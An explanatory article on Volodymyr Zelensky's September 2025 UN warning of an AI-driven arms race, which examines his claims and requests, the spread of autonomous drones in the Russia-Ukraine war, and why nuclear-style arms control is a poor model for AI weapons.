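# Zelensky's 2025 United Nations warning of an AI-driven arms race

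## What did Zelensky tell the United Nations, and what did he ask for?

On 24 September 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, told the United Nations General Assembly in New York that the world was in "the most destructive arms race in human history". The reason he gave was that artificial intelligence (AI) had become part of it. He called for global rules on AI in weapons and said they were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the speech concerned Russia's full-scale invasion, which Ukraine had been fighting for more than three and a half years.

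Zelensky spoke in the general debate, the round of speeches by national leaders near the start of the Assembly's yearly session. Over six days, representatives of all 193 member states and two observer delegations set out their priorities. Brazil traditionally goes first and the United States second. The 15-minute limit is voluntary, and speakers rarely keep to it, according to UN News' *Voices of the world gather at the UN* (2025). No vote follows, and the speeches are not binding, even on the speaker's own country.

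An arms race is a competition in which rivals keep adding or improving weapons in response to one another. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle steered either remotely by a person or by its own software. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone whose pilot picks the target through a camera is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if software helps it fly. Zelensky moved between drones and autonomous weapons in the speech, and some of what he said about drones has little to do with AI.

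### The week of the speech

Zelensky met the US president, Donald Trump, the day before. Trump and his officials had insisted that Ukraine would have to give up territory to end the war. After the meeting Trump wrote that Ukraine, with the European Union's support, could "fight and WIN all of Ukraine back in its original form", as Leff (2025) reported in *Ukraine’s Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race*. A journalist asked Trump whether NATO members should shoot down Russian aircraft that violate their airspace, and he said yes. Trump's tone had changed, but KSL's *Zelenskyy tells UN*, a Reuters report, found no sign that he had stepped up support. He had declined to impose powerful sanctions on Russia or to give new military aid beyond selling arms.

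Russian aircraft had meanwhile been appearing over NATO countries. Liang (2025) reports in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* that, according to the Polish prime minister, 21 drones entered Polish airspace on 10 September, mostly from Belarus, and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. The debris suggested that they were Gerberas, a Russian derivative of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone that can carry explosives or serve as a decoy. Russia denied targeting Poland, and the Belarusian chief of staff blamed electronic jamming by both sides in the war. Zelensky told the Assembly that there had been 19 drones and only four had come down. His figure of 19 matches the number of airspace breaches reported at the time in *Poland calls NATO meeting after downing Russian drones* (Hubenko, Ford and colleagues, 2025).

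Nine days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters reportedly flew up to 10 kilometres into Estonian airspace and stayed for 12 minutes, with their transponders off and no flight plans. A UN official described the reports at an emergency meeting of the Security Council on 22 September. Russia's representative replied that the jets had made a planned flight to Kaliningrad under international rules and that neighbouring countries had "imagined" the violation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Meets Again on Moscow’s Alleged Airspace Violations*. It was the first such meeting Estonia had called in its 34 years of UN membership, according to Estonian World's *the UN Security Council meeting on Russia’s violation of Estonian airspace*.

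That same evening, drone sightings halted flights at Copenhagen airport for nearly four hours, and Oslo closed its airspace overnight after another sighting. Jacobsen and Misra (2025) reported in *Drones disrupt flights at Copenhagen, Oslo airports* that Danish police had seen two or three large drones but recovered none. Rothe (2025) reported in *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic* that about 20,000 passengers faced cancellations and delays, and that the Danish prime minister did not rule out Russian involvement. On the day of the speech, drones also closed the airport at Aalborg, in northern Denmark, according to Camino Gonzalez (2025) in *Denmark*.

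Zelensky used all of this in his speech. He said, accurately, that the authorities could not tell what the drones at the airports were or who had sent them. Later he said that Russian drones were "already flying across Europe". The wreckage in Poland supported that claim, but nobody had yet established that the drones in Scandinavia were Russian.

### The argument

The official transcript, the President of Ukraine's *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025), opens with international law and turns to AI much later. Zelensky said that international law does not fully work unless a country has powerful friends willing to stand up for it, and that even then it needs weapons. He said several times that there are no security guarantees "except friends and weapons".

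Zelensky cited a long list of failures as evidence. People in Sudan, Somalia and Palestine had heard decades of statements. Hostages were still in Gaza. A year earlier he had warned the Assembly about the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, and it had lost power again the day before this speech. He argued that the drones over Poland showed that even membership of a long-standing alliance does not automatically make a country safe. He added that Europe had already lost Georgia, that Belarus was becoming dependent on Russia, and that the EU should send Moldova money and energy support before Europe lost it too.

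Zelensky then turned from weak institutions to weapons. He recalled the attempt on Trump's life during the 2024 campaign and the killings of the activist Charlie Kirk and of Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee in the United States. The attackers had used familiar weapons, rifles and a knife. He said that drone attacks are harder to stop and that the war had produced "tens of thousands of people who know how to professionally kill using drones".

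Zelensky then turned to the price of drones. He said that only the strongest countries could once afford them, but that even simple drones can now fly thousands of kilometres. North Korea had announced a test of an attack drone the week before, and Saudi Arabia, like Ukraine, knew the danger of Iranian drones. He asked what would happen when every type of drone became available to "small terrorist groups or cartels". This argument is about the spread of cheap weapons and doesn't depend on drones using AI.

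Only then did Zelensky turn to AI. He said companies were already working on drones that shoot down other drones, and that before long drones would fight each other, attack infrastructure and target people with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems". He was predicting autonomous weapons in the sense defined above. The sentence about the most destructive arms race came next, followed by his call for rules.

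A few lines later he qualified the point, perhaps without meaning to. He said cheap, simple, mass-produced drones had created "dead zones" stretching for dozens of kilometres where no vehicle moves and nothing lives, something people once imagined only after a nuclear strike. The drones had done this "without AI – yet". By his own account, then, the worst destruction he described did not involve AI, although in his famous sentence he had given AI as the reason this arms race is already the worst. The two passages are most consistent if he meant the superlative as a forecast of what the race will do once it includes autonomous drones.

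Ukraine is itself a leading competitor in the arms race Zelensky described, and he was open about it. Ukraine had drones with a range of 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres, and its sea drones had pushed what was left of the Russian navy into remote bays of the Black Sea. In the "Spiderweb" operation, by his account, cheap drones had destroyed or damaged dozens of Russian strategic bombers. He presented these weapons as forced on Ukraine and said that "only Russia deserves to be blamed" for their growing deadliness.

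The last part of Zelensky's argument was about cost, though he gave no figures. He said Ukraine was building schools and hospitals underground and spending more on shielding power stations than on sports or cultural buildings. Its farmers were learning to protect their machinery from FPV ("first-person view") drones, small and cheap aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera. He argued that stopping the war, "and with it, the global arms race", would be cheaper for everyone than living like this, guarding every port and ship against terrorists' sea drones, or wondering who would first build a simple drone carrying a nuclear warhead.

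With the words "and with it", Zelensky assumed that the arms race would end when Russia's war does. It is hard to see why it should if North Korea, Iran and perhaps soon the cartels can all have attack drones, as he had just argued. His point that weapons become deadlier with every year of fighting better supports a weaker claim, that peace in Ukraine would at least remove one of the things driving their development.

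### The requests

Zelensky asked for four things, and he was much more specific about some than about others.

Zelensky's request for rules on AI in weapons takes up two sentences. He named no treaty text, no forum for negotiations, no weapon or practice to prohibit, and no way to check compliance. He did not say whether a person should have to approve each attack. His comparison with nuclear weapons was only about urgency, and he proposed no counterpart to the treaty and international inspections that states use to limit the spread of those weapons. UN News had announced that leaders would meet in New York the next day to discuss a framework for governing AI, but he did not mention this possible venue. The idea was not new, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described him as echoing the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Zelensky added the standing of a leader whose country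 was fighting a drone war.

His second request, to restore "real, working cooperation" for peace and security, was even vaguer. He said only that in a few years it might be too late.

He was far more concrete about Russia. He asked governments to stop funding the war through trade with Russia, condemn it openly, and help bring home prisoners of war and abducted children. He also wanted them to force Russia to stop, with weapons if necessary. He put this first, saying that "only then" would there be a real chance that the arms race would not end in catastrophe. On this reading, AI is another reason to help Ukraine now, and the world would be better placed to agree on the rules afterwards.

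Zelensky's fourth request was also an offer: Ukraine had decided to open up its arms exports and wanted partners to buy its weapons and produce them jointly. According to KSL, Ukraine had tightly restricted such sales to keep the technology out of enemy hands, and was now relaxing the limits where its own stocks were covered. KSL saw this as a way to shore up fragile relations with foreign partners. "You don't need to start this race from scratch," Zelensky told the other governments. He had just called the race the most destructive in history, yet this amounts to inviting them to join it with a head start. The invitation can be defended on his opening premise that only friends and weapons protect a country, since a country should then have both until something better exists. But he did not say whether the rules he wanted would apply to the drones Ukraine was selling.

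Zelensky's office emphasized his appeal about Russia more than his warning about AI. Its summary of the speech (President of Ukraine, 2025) has a headline about UN pressure on Russia and first mentions AI in the sixth paragraph. The United Nations' digest of the day's speeches, *Rules-Based Order ‘Best Defence’ against Law of Strongest*, repeats his line about the arms race but omits the reference to AI and the call for rules. News coverage put more emphasis on AI. UN News' *We have no choice but to fight, Ukraine’s Zelenskyy tells world leaders* has a section headed "AI-fuelled global arms race", and Leff opened with the warning of an AI-driven war.

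### His other speeches

Zelensky had also spoken at a UN Security Council meeting on Ukraine the day before, and he did not mention AI. The President of Ukraine's *Address by the President at the High-Level Meeting* (2025) appeals to the Council's permanent members to press Russia into peace. He said China could compel Moscow to stop if it wanted to, and the United States could push harder. He proposed a joint system to shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine. He also cited the Budapest Memorandum, which was meant to guarantee Ukraine's security in return for giving up its nuclear weapons, as proof that international promises can be empty. The omission of AI is only weak evidence about his priorities, since the meeting had a narrower subject. Still, the United States, China and Russia were all present, and rules on military AI would have little effect without them.

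He had raised AI weapons at the Assembly once before, in a single sentence of *Nowadays humanity must act in full solidarity to save lives* (Zelenskyy, 2023). He said that AI could be trained for combat before it learned to help humanity. The speech was mainly about Russia's use of food, energy and abducted children as weapons, and he did not ask for rules on AI. His next speech, *There Can Be No Just Peace Without Ukraine* (President of Ukraine, 2024), dealt with nuclear power plants and his plan for ending the war, and did not mention AI.

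Eight months before the 2025 warning, Zelensky had treated AI as a race to win. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he complained that Europe was falling behind America and China in AI and was often "more focused on regulation than on freedom" (President of Ukraine, *Europe Needs to Compete for the Top Spot*, 2025). He also faulted Brussels for hesitating when "smart regulation" was needed. He was talking about technology companies and economic strength, so this does not contradict a call for rules on weapons. That call did not become a regular part of his major speeches. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he repeated that weapons were evolving faster than the political decisions meant to stop them (President of Ukraine, 2026). He described Shahed drones that now had jet engines and could carry smaller drones, and asked for air defence, security guarantees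 and action against Russian oil tankers.

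## How far had AI entered the drone war, and how far has it gone since?

Zelensky told the General Assembly in September 2025 that drones had emptied long stretches of the front "without AI – yet". Software was already guiding some drones by then, and a Ukrainian developer says his had killed Russian soldiers in a test with no person choosing the target. In ordinary use, people still picked what to attack. Over the following year, both armies tested drones that choose their own targets, and one of Russia's reportedly killed three civilians. On the public evidence, neither army had made such drones its normal way of fighting by late 2026.

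Drones account for over 95% of strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). This figure includes drones with and without AI, and it does not measure the share of deaths and injuries that drones cause. Fedorov was also arguing for more machines, in what he called an "Army of Robots".

### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

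The pilot of an FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the camera's picture to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. A jammer disrupts that link with radio noise. If this happens close to the target, the pilot loses control when steering matters most. Long-range drones have a second weak point, satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or mislead with false signals.

Both sides have responded to jamming in two ways. One is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so a person stays in control until the end, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The other is to give the drone software that can carry on when the link fails. This software takes over part of the operator's job, and heavier jamming gives an army reason to hand over more of it.

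Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, notes that software is also cheap, needs little space or power, and moves easily from one type of aircraft to another. It adds that part of the idea is old, since Tomahawk cruise missiles were navigating without satellites in the 1980s by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Cheap drones can now carry enough computing power to recognise objects as well as terrain.

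Russian developers were working on AI for drones well before Zelensky's speech. According to the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology was discussing drone cameras and navigation without GPS in 2022, and was later named on patents for recognising military vehicles. In 2023 a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told Russia's defence ministry about talks with another team on a guidance system for FPV drones.

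Better guidance also saves drones. A hypothetical unit that hits with one flight in five uses an average of five drones per hit. If software raised its hit rate to one in two, it would use two. The saving is largest where jamming has made hits rarest.

The fighting also supplies material for training the software. Enabled Intelligence, an American company that prepares data for the US military, added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library. The footage shows aircraft, vehicles and activity on the ground in varied weather and terrain, according to Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*. The company's chief executive said the footage was valuable because it was real rather than simulated.

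### What the software was doing by September 2025

"AI drone" can mean several things, and the difference lies in how much a person still decides.

| Capability | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Helps keep the drone steady, at most | Steers throughout and chooses the target |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch | Chooses the target before the software takes over |
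| Target recognition | Spots and marks likely targets | Decides which of them to attack |
| Coordinated swarm | Coordinates several drones | Sets the task and may still choose the targets |
| Full autonomy | Searches for, chooses and attacks a target | Launches the drone, usually towards a chosen area |

These capabilities need not arrive in this order. A person can make every decision to attack for a swarm, and a single drone can be fully autonomous.

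In September 2025, operators ordinarily flew drones remotely, and the main use of AI in an attack was terminal guidance, in which software locks on to a target the operator has chosen. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reported in August 2026 that the two armies had until then used machine vision on a large scale only for this final stage. Zelensky's "without AI – yet" was therefore too sweeping for the drone war as a whole, though it may well have been true of the dead zones he was talking about.

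Some reports from that summer suggested that AI had gone much further. In June 2025, *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* (Коваленко, 2025) relayed a Financial Times story that Ukrainian AI drones were striking Russian targets without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could describe a drone that flies itself to a place someone chose before launch, so the story isn't good evidence that software was choosing targets. Swarms were at an earlier stage. Lancaster University's *Zelensky says a destructive drone arms race looms* reports that Mark Lacy, a senior lecturer there, argued after the speech that coordinated autonomous swarms had so far been confined to science-fiction films, but that early signs of them were now visible, including in Ukraine's forces.

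At least one Ukrainian unit had apparently tested fully autonomous drones in combat. The drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described the test to *New Scientist* in June 2026 and said it had taken place about two years earlier. According to Сизов, the drones flew into an assigned area near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and lost contact with their operator. They then searched for targets, assessed them and attacked on their own. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that they killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

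The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyi supplied the technology and spoke at a press conference that the Ukrainian embassy organised. The drones had no contact with their operator when they attacked, and the account of what they hit is based on the bodies and wrecked equipment in the area afterwards. But in Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he describes it as a test that was never put into wider use, rather than as the start of a new kind of war. If his account is right, Ukraine had already carried out, on a small scale, the kind of attack without human involvement that Zelensky predicted in 2025.

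### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case since the speech is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

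Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it was to choose its exact target from the kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise, in this case propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks; The Insider reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and blew up beside it.

The investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The aircraft they examined carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers made for robotics, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data were not encrypted, so the investigators could view stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone was meant to attack.

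The code is the strongest evidence. A missing antenna is weaker evidence, because a drone flying a fixed course or controlled by cable doesn't need one either. All of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, but Meduza points out that their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

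*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", as most headlines did. If the investigators are right, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody acted after launch and the software made the final choice. But a person had chosen the petrol station, which put civilians in danger before any software was involved. The deaths seem to have happened because the drone flew badly, not because its software mistook people for its target.

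The Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that work without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). This strike gives little support to the claim that they are safer. A human pilot could also have hit the building, but one with a working link might have seen the people and turned away, though it is unclear whether a Russian pilot sent to attack a petrol station would have done so.

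Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer inside the drone was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product costing a few hundred dollars. The company said it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with it. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings dated the module to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. Export controls have not kept these parts out of Russia, though they may have made them scarcer or more expensive there.

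### Both armies in late 2026

The Zaporizhzhia strike was one of a series of trials. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones against the city since May, and investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Fedorov said that Ukraine was running its own trials in Russian-occupied Crimea, using systems that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Ukrainian trials.

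Officially, Ukraine was more cautious. Its defence ministry set up an AI centre called A1 in March 2026 to speed up the military's use of AI. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question isn't how to reach 100% autonomy", June 2026), the centre described its approach as "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each attack. The Crimean trials are hard to reconcile with that approach unless Ukraine applies it to regular operations but not to experiments.

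Meanwhile, systems short of full autonomy had spread. Dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The term "autonomous" is used broadly in this market, and a person may still choose the target of a drone sold as autonomous. In October, a Ukrainian user quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов»* described target recognition in which the AI detects a target a kilometre away that the operator may not have noticed and marks it with a small square. The article's headline describes a greater degree of autonomy, with drones that find and hit a target "without an operator".

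Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, which sells the technology, told NPR that it can make a force "10,000 times more effective". Better aim alone cannot explain a gain that large. A drone can hit at most once per flight, so piloted drones would have to hit only once in 10,000 attempts for accuracy to improve that much. He may have meant that one person could direct a very large number of drones, but no evidence from the war shows a gain close to that size.

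Russia was using AI in more than its small drones. The Molfar Intelligence Institute describes Russian drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with an operator. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some can also search for and choose targets themselves.

Russian and Ukrainian sources agree to some extent on what AI still can't do. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, said in November 2026 that AI could not yet replace an experienced FPV pilot in the search for camouflaged targets. He argued that a neural network can recognise a military vehicle, but a person can work out from indirect signs where one is hidden. Life.ru, which published his remarks in *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026), receives money from the Russian government. In Ukraine, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного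 зв’язку* (2026) similarly concluded in September that AI helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot fully replace the operator.

Kuzyakin's point may help explain the choice of target in Zaporizhzhia. Propane tanks at a petrol station stand still, look much alike and have no camouflage, whereas soldiers hide their vehicles. If software works best on unhidden objects, autonomous attacks may spread to fuel depots and other fixed sites sooner than to the front line, which would endanger the civilians who work at those sites or live near them.

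### The speech of September 2026

Zelensky returned to the subject at the General Assembly on 23 September 2026. He spoke in English for about 25 minutes and, as in 2025, devoted much of the speech to Russia. He called Vladimir Putin "Patient Zero", the source from which the idea of war keeps spreading. He said that Russia had lost 248,964 soldiers, killed or badly wounded, between January and August while capturing just over 1,000 square kilometres. In the excerpts published in Meduza's *‘Putin is patient zero. He must be stopped’* (2026), he gives this as 248 "lives" per square kilometre, which counts the badly wounded as dead. He also defended attacks on Russia's revenues and called for steps to reduce the fighting before winter.

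Zelensky said there was a real chance that AI, and not only people, would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield as early as the following year, and that peace had to come before then. He said the world could slow the development of lethal weapons, and he listed the danger alongside threats to energy and food. He added that only people's courage still worked in the war as it had in 2022, and that nobody knew whether it would in future. The fullest account of these remarks is Дзеркало тижня's *Зеленський* (2026), in a Ukrainian translation.

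He then argued more broadly that humanity should be at peace when AI begins to shape the physical world. AI's supporters, he said, describe it as mostly digital for now but expect that to change one day. РБК-Україна's *Зеленський* (2026) also reports his call for world leaders to deliberately slow weapons development. His office again gave priority to the appeal about Russia. Its summary in President of Ukraine's *Putin Is “Patient Zero”* (2026) is about stopping Putin and forcing Russia to de-escalate, and does not mention AI.

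Whether Zelensky's forecasts hold up depends on how much AI must decide for them to count as correct. In 2025 he predicted that drones would soon attack infrastructure and people with almost no human involvement. If the Ukrainian findings are right, a Russian drone tried to attack infrastructure in this way a little over nine months later. Taken literally, his 2026 warning was out of date when he gave it, because software had already begun to make some decisions in both armies' trials. It makes more sense as a forecast that such decisions will become common enough in 2027 to affect the course of the fighting. That is possible, but neither the trials nor the limits Kuzyakin describes show that it will happen so soon.

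The incentives do point that way. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that they will lead to machines completely replacing humans in targeting. Ukraine faces them too. Its defence ministry had opened a centre that spring to speed up the military's adoption of AI, which makes Zelensky's appeal to slow down awkward. He could reply that a country under attack cannot slow down alone, which is also his reason for putting peace first. Peace would at least end the supply of new combat footage, though developers would keep what they had already collected.

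## Is this the most destructive arms race in human history?

The AI arms race is probably not the most destructive in history if "destructive" means how much damage the weapons could do. Nuclear arsenals could still do far more damage than all the drones in Ukraine, and AI had little to do with most of the damage drones had done by 2025. But drones have killed many people in battle and spread much more easily than nuclear weapons, which have not been used in war since 1945. Zelensky claimed that this arms race is the worst ever, that AI makes it so, and that stopping Russia would stop it. Each claim is easier to defend as a forecast or in a weaker form.

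Early commentators mostly discussed the danger rather than whether this was the most destructive arms race in history. Mark Lacy, in an article for The Conversation that Lancaster University summarised, took the prospect of autonomous swarms seriously, but his headline added that "dystopia isn't inevitable". The columnist Les Whittington was more emphatic. In *At the UN, Zelenskyy urges action to avert a world of war*, published in The Hill Times, he called the speech "epoch-defining" and warned of AI-driven drone warfare "that will leave no one safe". Most of his column reproduces the speech, edited for length. The edited version omits the two passages that fit the warning least well, the phrase "without AI – yet" and the offer to export arms.

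### The nuclear comparison

The American nuclear arsenal peaked at 31,700 warheads in 1966 and the Soviet one at more than 40,700 in 1986, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of about 83%, most of it in the 1990s.

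The nuclear weapons that remain are still far more destructive than drones. North Korea has the smallest arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states, and most of its tests for which Kristensen and colleagues list a size were 10 to 20 kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Matching a single 10-kiloton bomb would take five million FPV drones carrying two kilograms of explosive each, or 200,000 drones carrying 50 kilograms each, roughly the load of a Shahed. Energy is a crude measure, because a drone can put its explosive exactly where the pilot wants it. But about 9,745 nuclear warheads are available for use, and accuracy can't make up for that difference in energy.

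The nuclear arms race also continues. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in a year. China's arsenal, at around 620 warheads, is growing faster than any other, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). So even among the arms races of 2025, the drone race did not have the greatest capacity for destruction. The two overlap in Ukraine, where Russia has fired nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles with conventional warheads.

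Zelensky's claim looks stronger if we compare arms races by the harm they have already done. *nuclear weapons by country* cites a 1945 government report that counted 105,000 dead and 94,000 injured in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though later estimates are higher. But the United States dropped both bombs before it had a nuclear-armed rival, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though testing has harmed people.

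Drones cause up to 70 to 80% of casualties in Ukraine, according to commanders cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Zelensky said 248,964 Russian soldiers were killed or badly wounded in the first eight months of 2026. Applying the commanders' percentages to his figure gives 174,000 to 199,000 drone casualties, close to the toll of the two atomic bombings. This estimate is very rough and probably high, since it combines Ukraine's count of its enemy's losses with the commanders' upper figure. But even if the true number were a tenth of that, the drone war would have caused far more battlefield casualties than the nuclear arms race.

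Death tolls cannot justify calling this the most destructive arms race in human history. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, many of them with artillery, aircraft and tanks that rival powers had been improving in response to one another. It is also unclear how many of the people killed by drones would otherwise have survived. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, discussing a war in which the Sudanese paramilitary RSF uses drones, said they had added to traditional weapons rather than replaced them, allowing more devastation over a larger area. His interviewer pointed out that an earlier war, fought from Toyotas with light arms and no drones, had also killed hundreds of thousands.

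The best support for Zelensky's claim is how easily drones spread. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons. A $500 drone can destroy a $5 million rocket launcher, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. In it, the Ukrainian drone maker Valeriy Borovyk says that "any country" could do the same to a bigger country. Re: Russia (2025) calls the FPV drone "the Kalashnikov of the 21st century". Phar Kim Beng, in Malay Mail (2026), notes that drones have already changed conflicts across West Asia and that armed groups in parts of Africa are experimenting with commercial models.

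Fighting a war with drones takes more than owning them. Re: Russia cites an argument by Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen that new weapons seldom transform warfare until armies reorganise around them. Ukraine did reorganise, and in 2023 its government launched Brave1 to bring together the military, investors and weapons companies. By April 2026 Brave1 had awarded more than 500 grants and counted over 1,500 companies in a sector that had started almost from zero, according to Daily Maverick (2026). Few armed groups could build anything like this, but they don't need to in order to close an airport or kill a politician, which is the kind of danger Zelensky described when he spoke of terrorists and cartels.

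### How much difference AI makes

If drones had created the dead zones "without AI – yet", as Zelensky said, then low prices and mass production explain most of the destruction up to that point. The argument that AI will make drones more destructive rests on the idea that autonomy removes limits that still hold piloted drones back.

Each FPV drone needs someone to fly it, so a group with five trained pilots can attack with about five drones at a time, however many it owns. If the drones could find and attack targets themselves, the same five people could launch hundreds. This would matter more to a small group than to an army with thousands of pilots, because the group could attack on a scale that now takes a military unit. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued for a treaty to stop the spread of small, mass-produced AI weapons, according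 to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). He also helped fund *Slaughterbots*, a short film that dramatises the danger.

The radio link also limits drones, because jamming has become "ever-present on the battlefield", according to The Dispatch. Software that works without the link removes that limit and, unlike fibre-optic cable, doesn't restrict the drone's range.

Human restraint is the hardest limit to measure. A pilot can refuse an order, or turn away on seeing that a target is a civilian. António Costa, the president of the European Council, warned that autonomous weapons threaten "to remove human accountability from decisions of life and death", according to UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a war reporter who spent time with drone units argues that an autonomous arms race is wearing away the rules that separate civilians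 from combatants. But people were still flying most of the drones in May 2025, when the commentary appeared, so autonomy can't account for much of the erosion the reporter had seen. Replacing human pilots would also remove those who choose to attack civilians.

AI could reduce the destruction in some ways. Phar concedes that precision-guided weapons can do less collateral damage than indiscriminate bombardment, though he thinks the new systems make the world more dangerous overall. Zelensky's own example of progress towards autonomy was a drone that shoots down other drones, which could protect a power station as well as a tank. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help interceptors more than attackers, but if it does, the race may become more automated without becoming deadlier.

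Ferguson (2025), in *The Age of AI Drone Warfare Is Coming*, expected AI to make that summer's drone war "look quaint". Events have moved somewhat in that direction. By September 2026, Zelensky was pointing to autonomous weapons already being tested on Ukrainians, according to Дзеркало тижня. That October, in an introduction to experts' views on his warning, РБК-Україна wrote that AI could radically change the battlefield within months. This all supports the view that AI could make the arms race much worse, but it doesn't mean AI caused the destruction Zelensky described in 2025.

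### Would stopping Russia stop the race?

Zelensky later made a weaker claim. In 2025 he spoke of stopping the war "and with it, the global arms race". The day after his 2026 speech, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported a Telegram post in which he said that ending the war would slow the development of deadly weapons that would soon threaten the whole world.

The weaker version of the claim is plausible. In Ukraine, each side sees within weeks what the other has changed and responds, which no test range can reproduce. Peace would end this cycle, but more than a thousand Ukrainian weapons companies would lose much of their home market and have good reason to sell abroad. The technology might then develop more slowly but spread faster.

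The competition between the United States and China would very probably continue even if Russia withdrew from Ukraine. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and presented it as a way to offset China's advantage in numbers. Both countries have seen in Ukraine what such weapons can do, and American developers have gained combat footage to train software on. But the programme is meant for a possible war in the Pacific, which would be just as possible after a Russian withdrawal. Phar describes military planners across Asia building AI into surveillance, targeting and command systems, and most of their rivalries have nothing to do with Ukraine.

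Some of the competition isn't military. Francis (2026), in *World War AI*, describes the race to build smarter AI as the world's newest arms race and says that no one agrees on how to stop it. Armies can adapt much of what commercial laboratories produce. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected global efforts to control AI, according to Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026). Peace in Ukraine would not resolve his objection to international control of the technology.

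### Why nuclear rules are a poor model

Zelensky compared rules on AI weapons with nuclear non-proliferation only in terms of urgency. The nuclear system would be hard to copy in practice because it relies on things inspectors can find and measure.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and usually require large, specialised plants. Inspectors can visit those plants, weigh the material and check the amounts against what a government has declared. Even where inspectors have no access, outsiders can estimate how many bombs a state could build. SIPRI thinks that North Korea has assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more. Kristensen and colleagues stress that such figures are uncertain because states keep the exact numbers secret, but historical records, public information and occasional leaks allow a useful estimate.

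Software leaves no comparable trail. A developer can copy a targeting program in seconds and install it on thousands of drones. Two drones can have the same camera and computer and look identical from outside, even though only one needs a person's approval to attack. An update could remove that requirement overnight. Even in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had wreckage and unencrypted code, they had to infer that nobody was steering the drone. An army that expected an investigation would encrypt the code.

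Computer chips would probably be harder to control than uranium, even though few companies can make the best ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported in June 2025 that a powerful AI chip could cost up to $50,000, too much for most drones, but predicted that phone makers would soon bring the price down. The drones in Zaporizhzhia carried modules that cost a few hundred dollars. A system to control chips at that price would have to track millions of ordinary civilian products.

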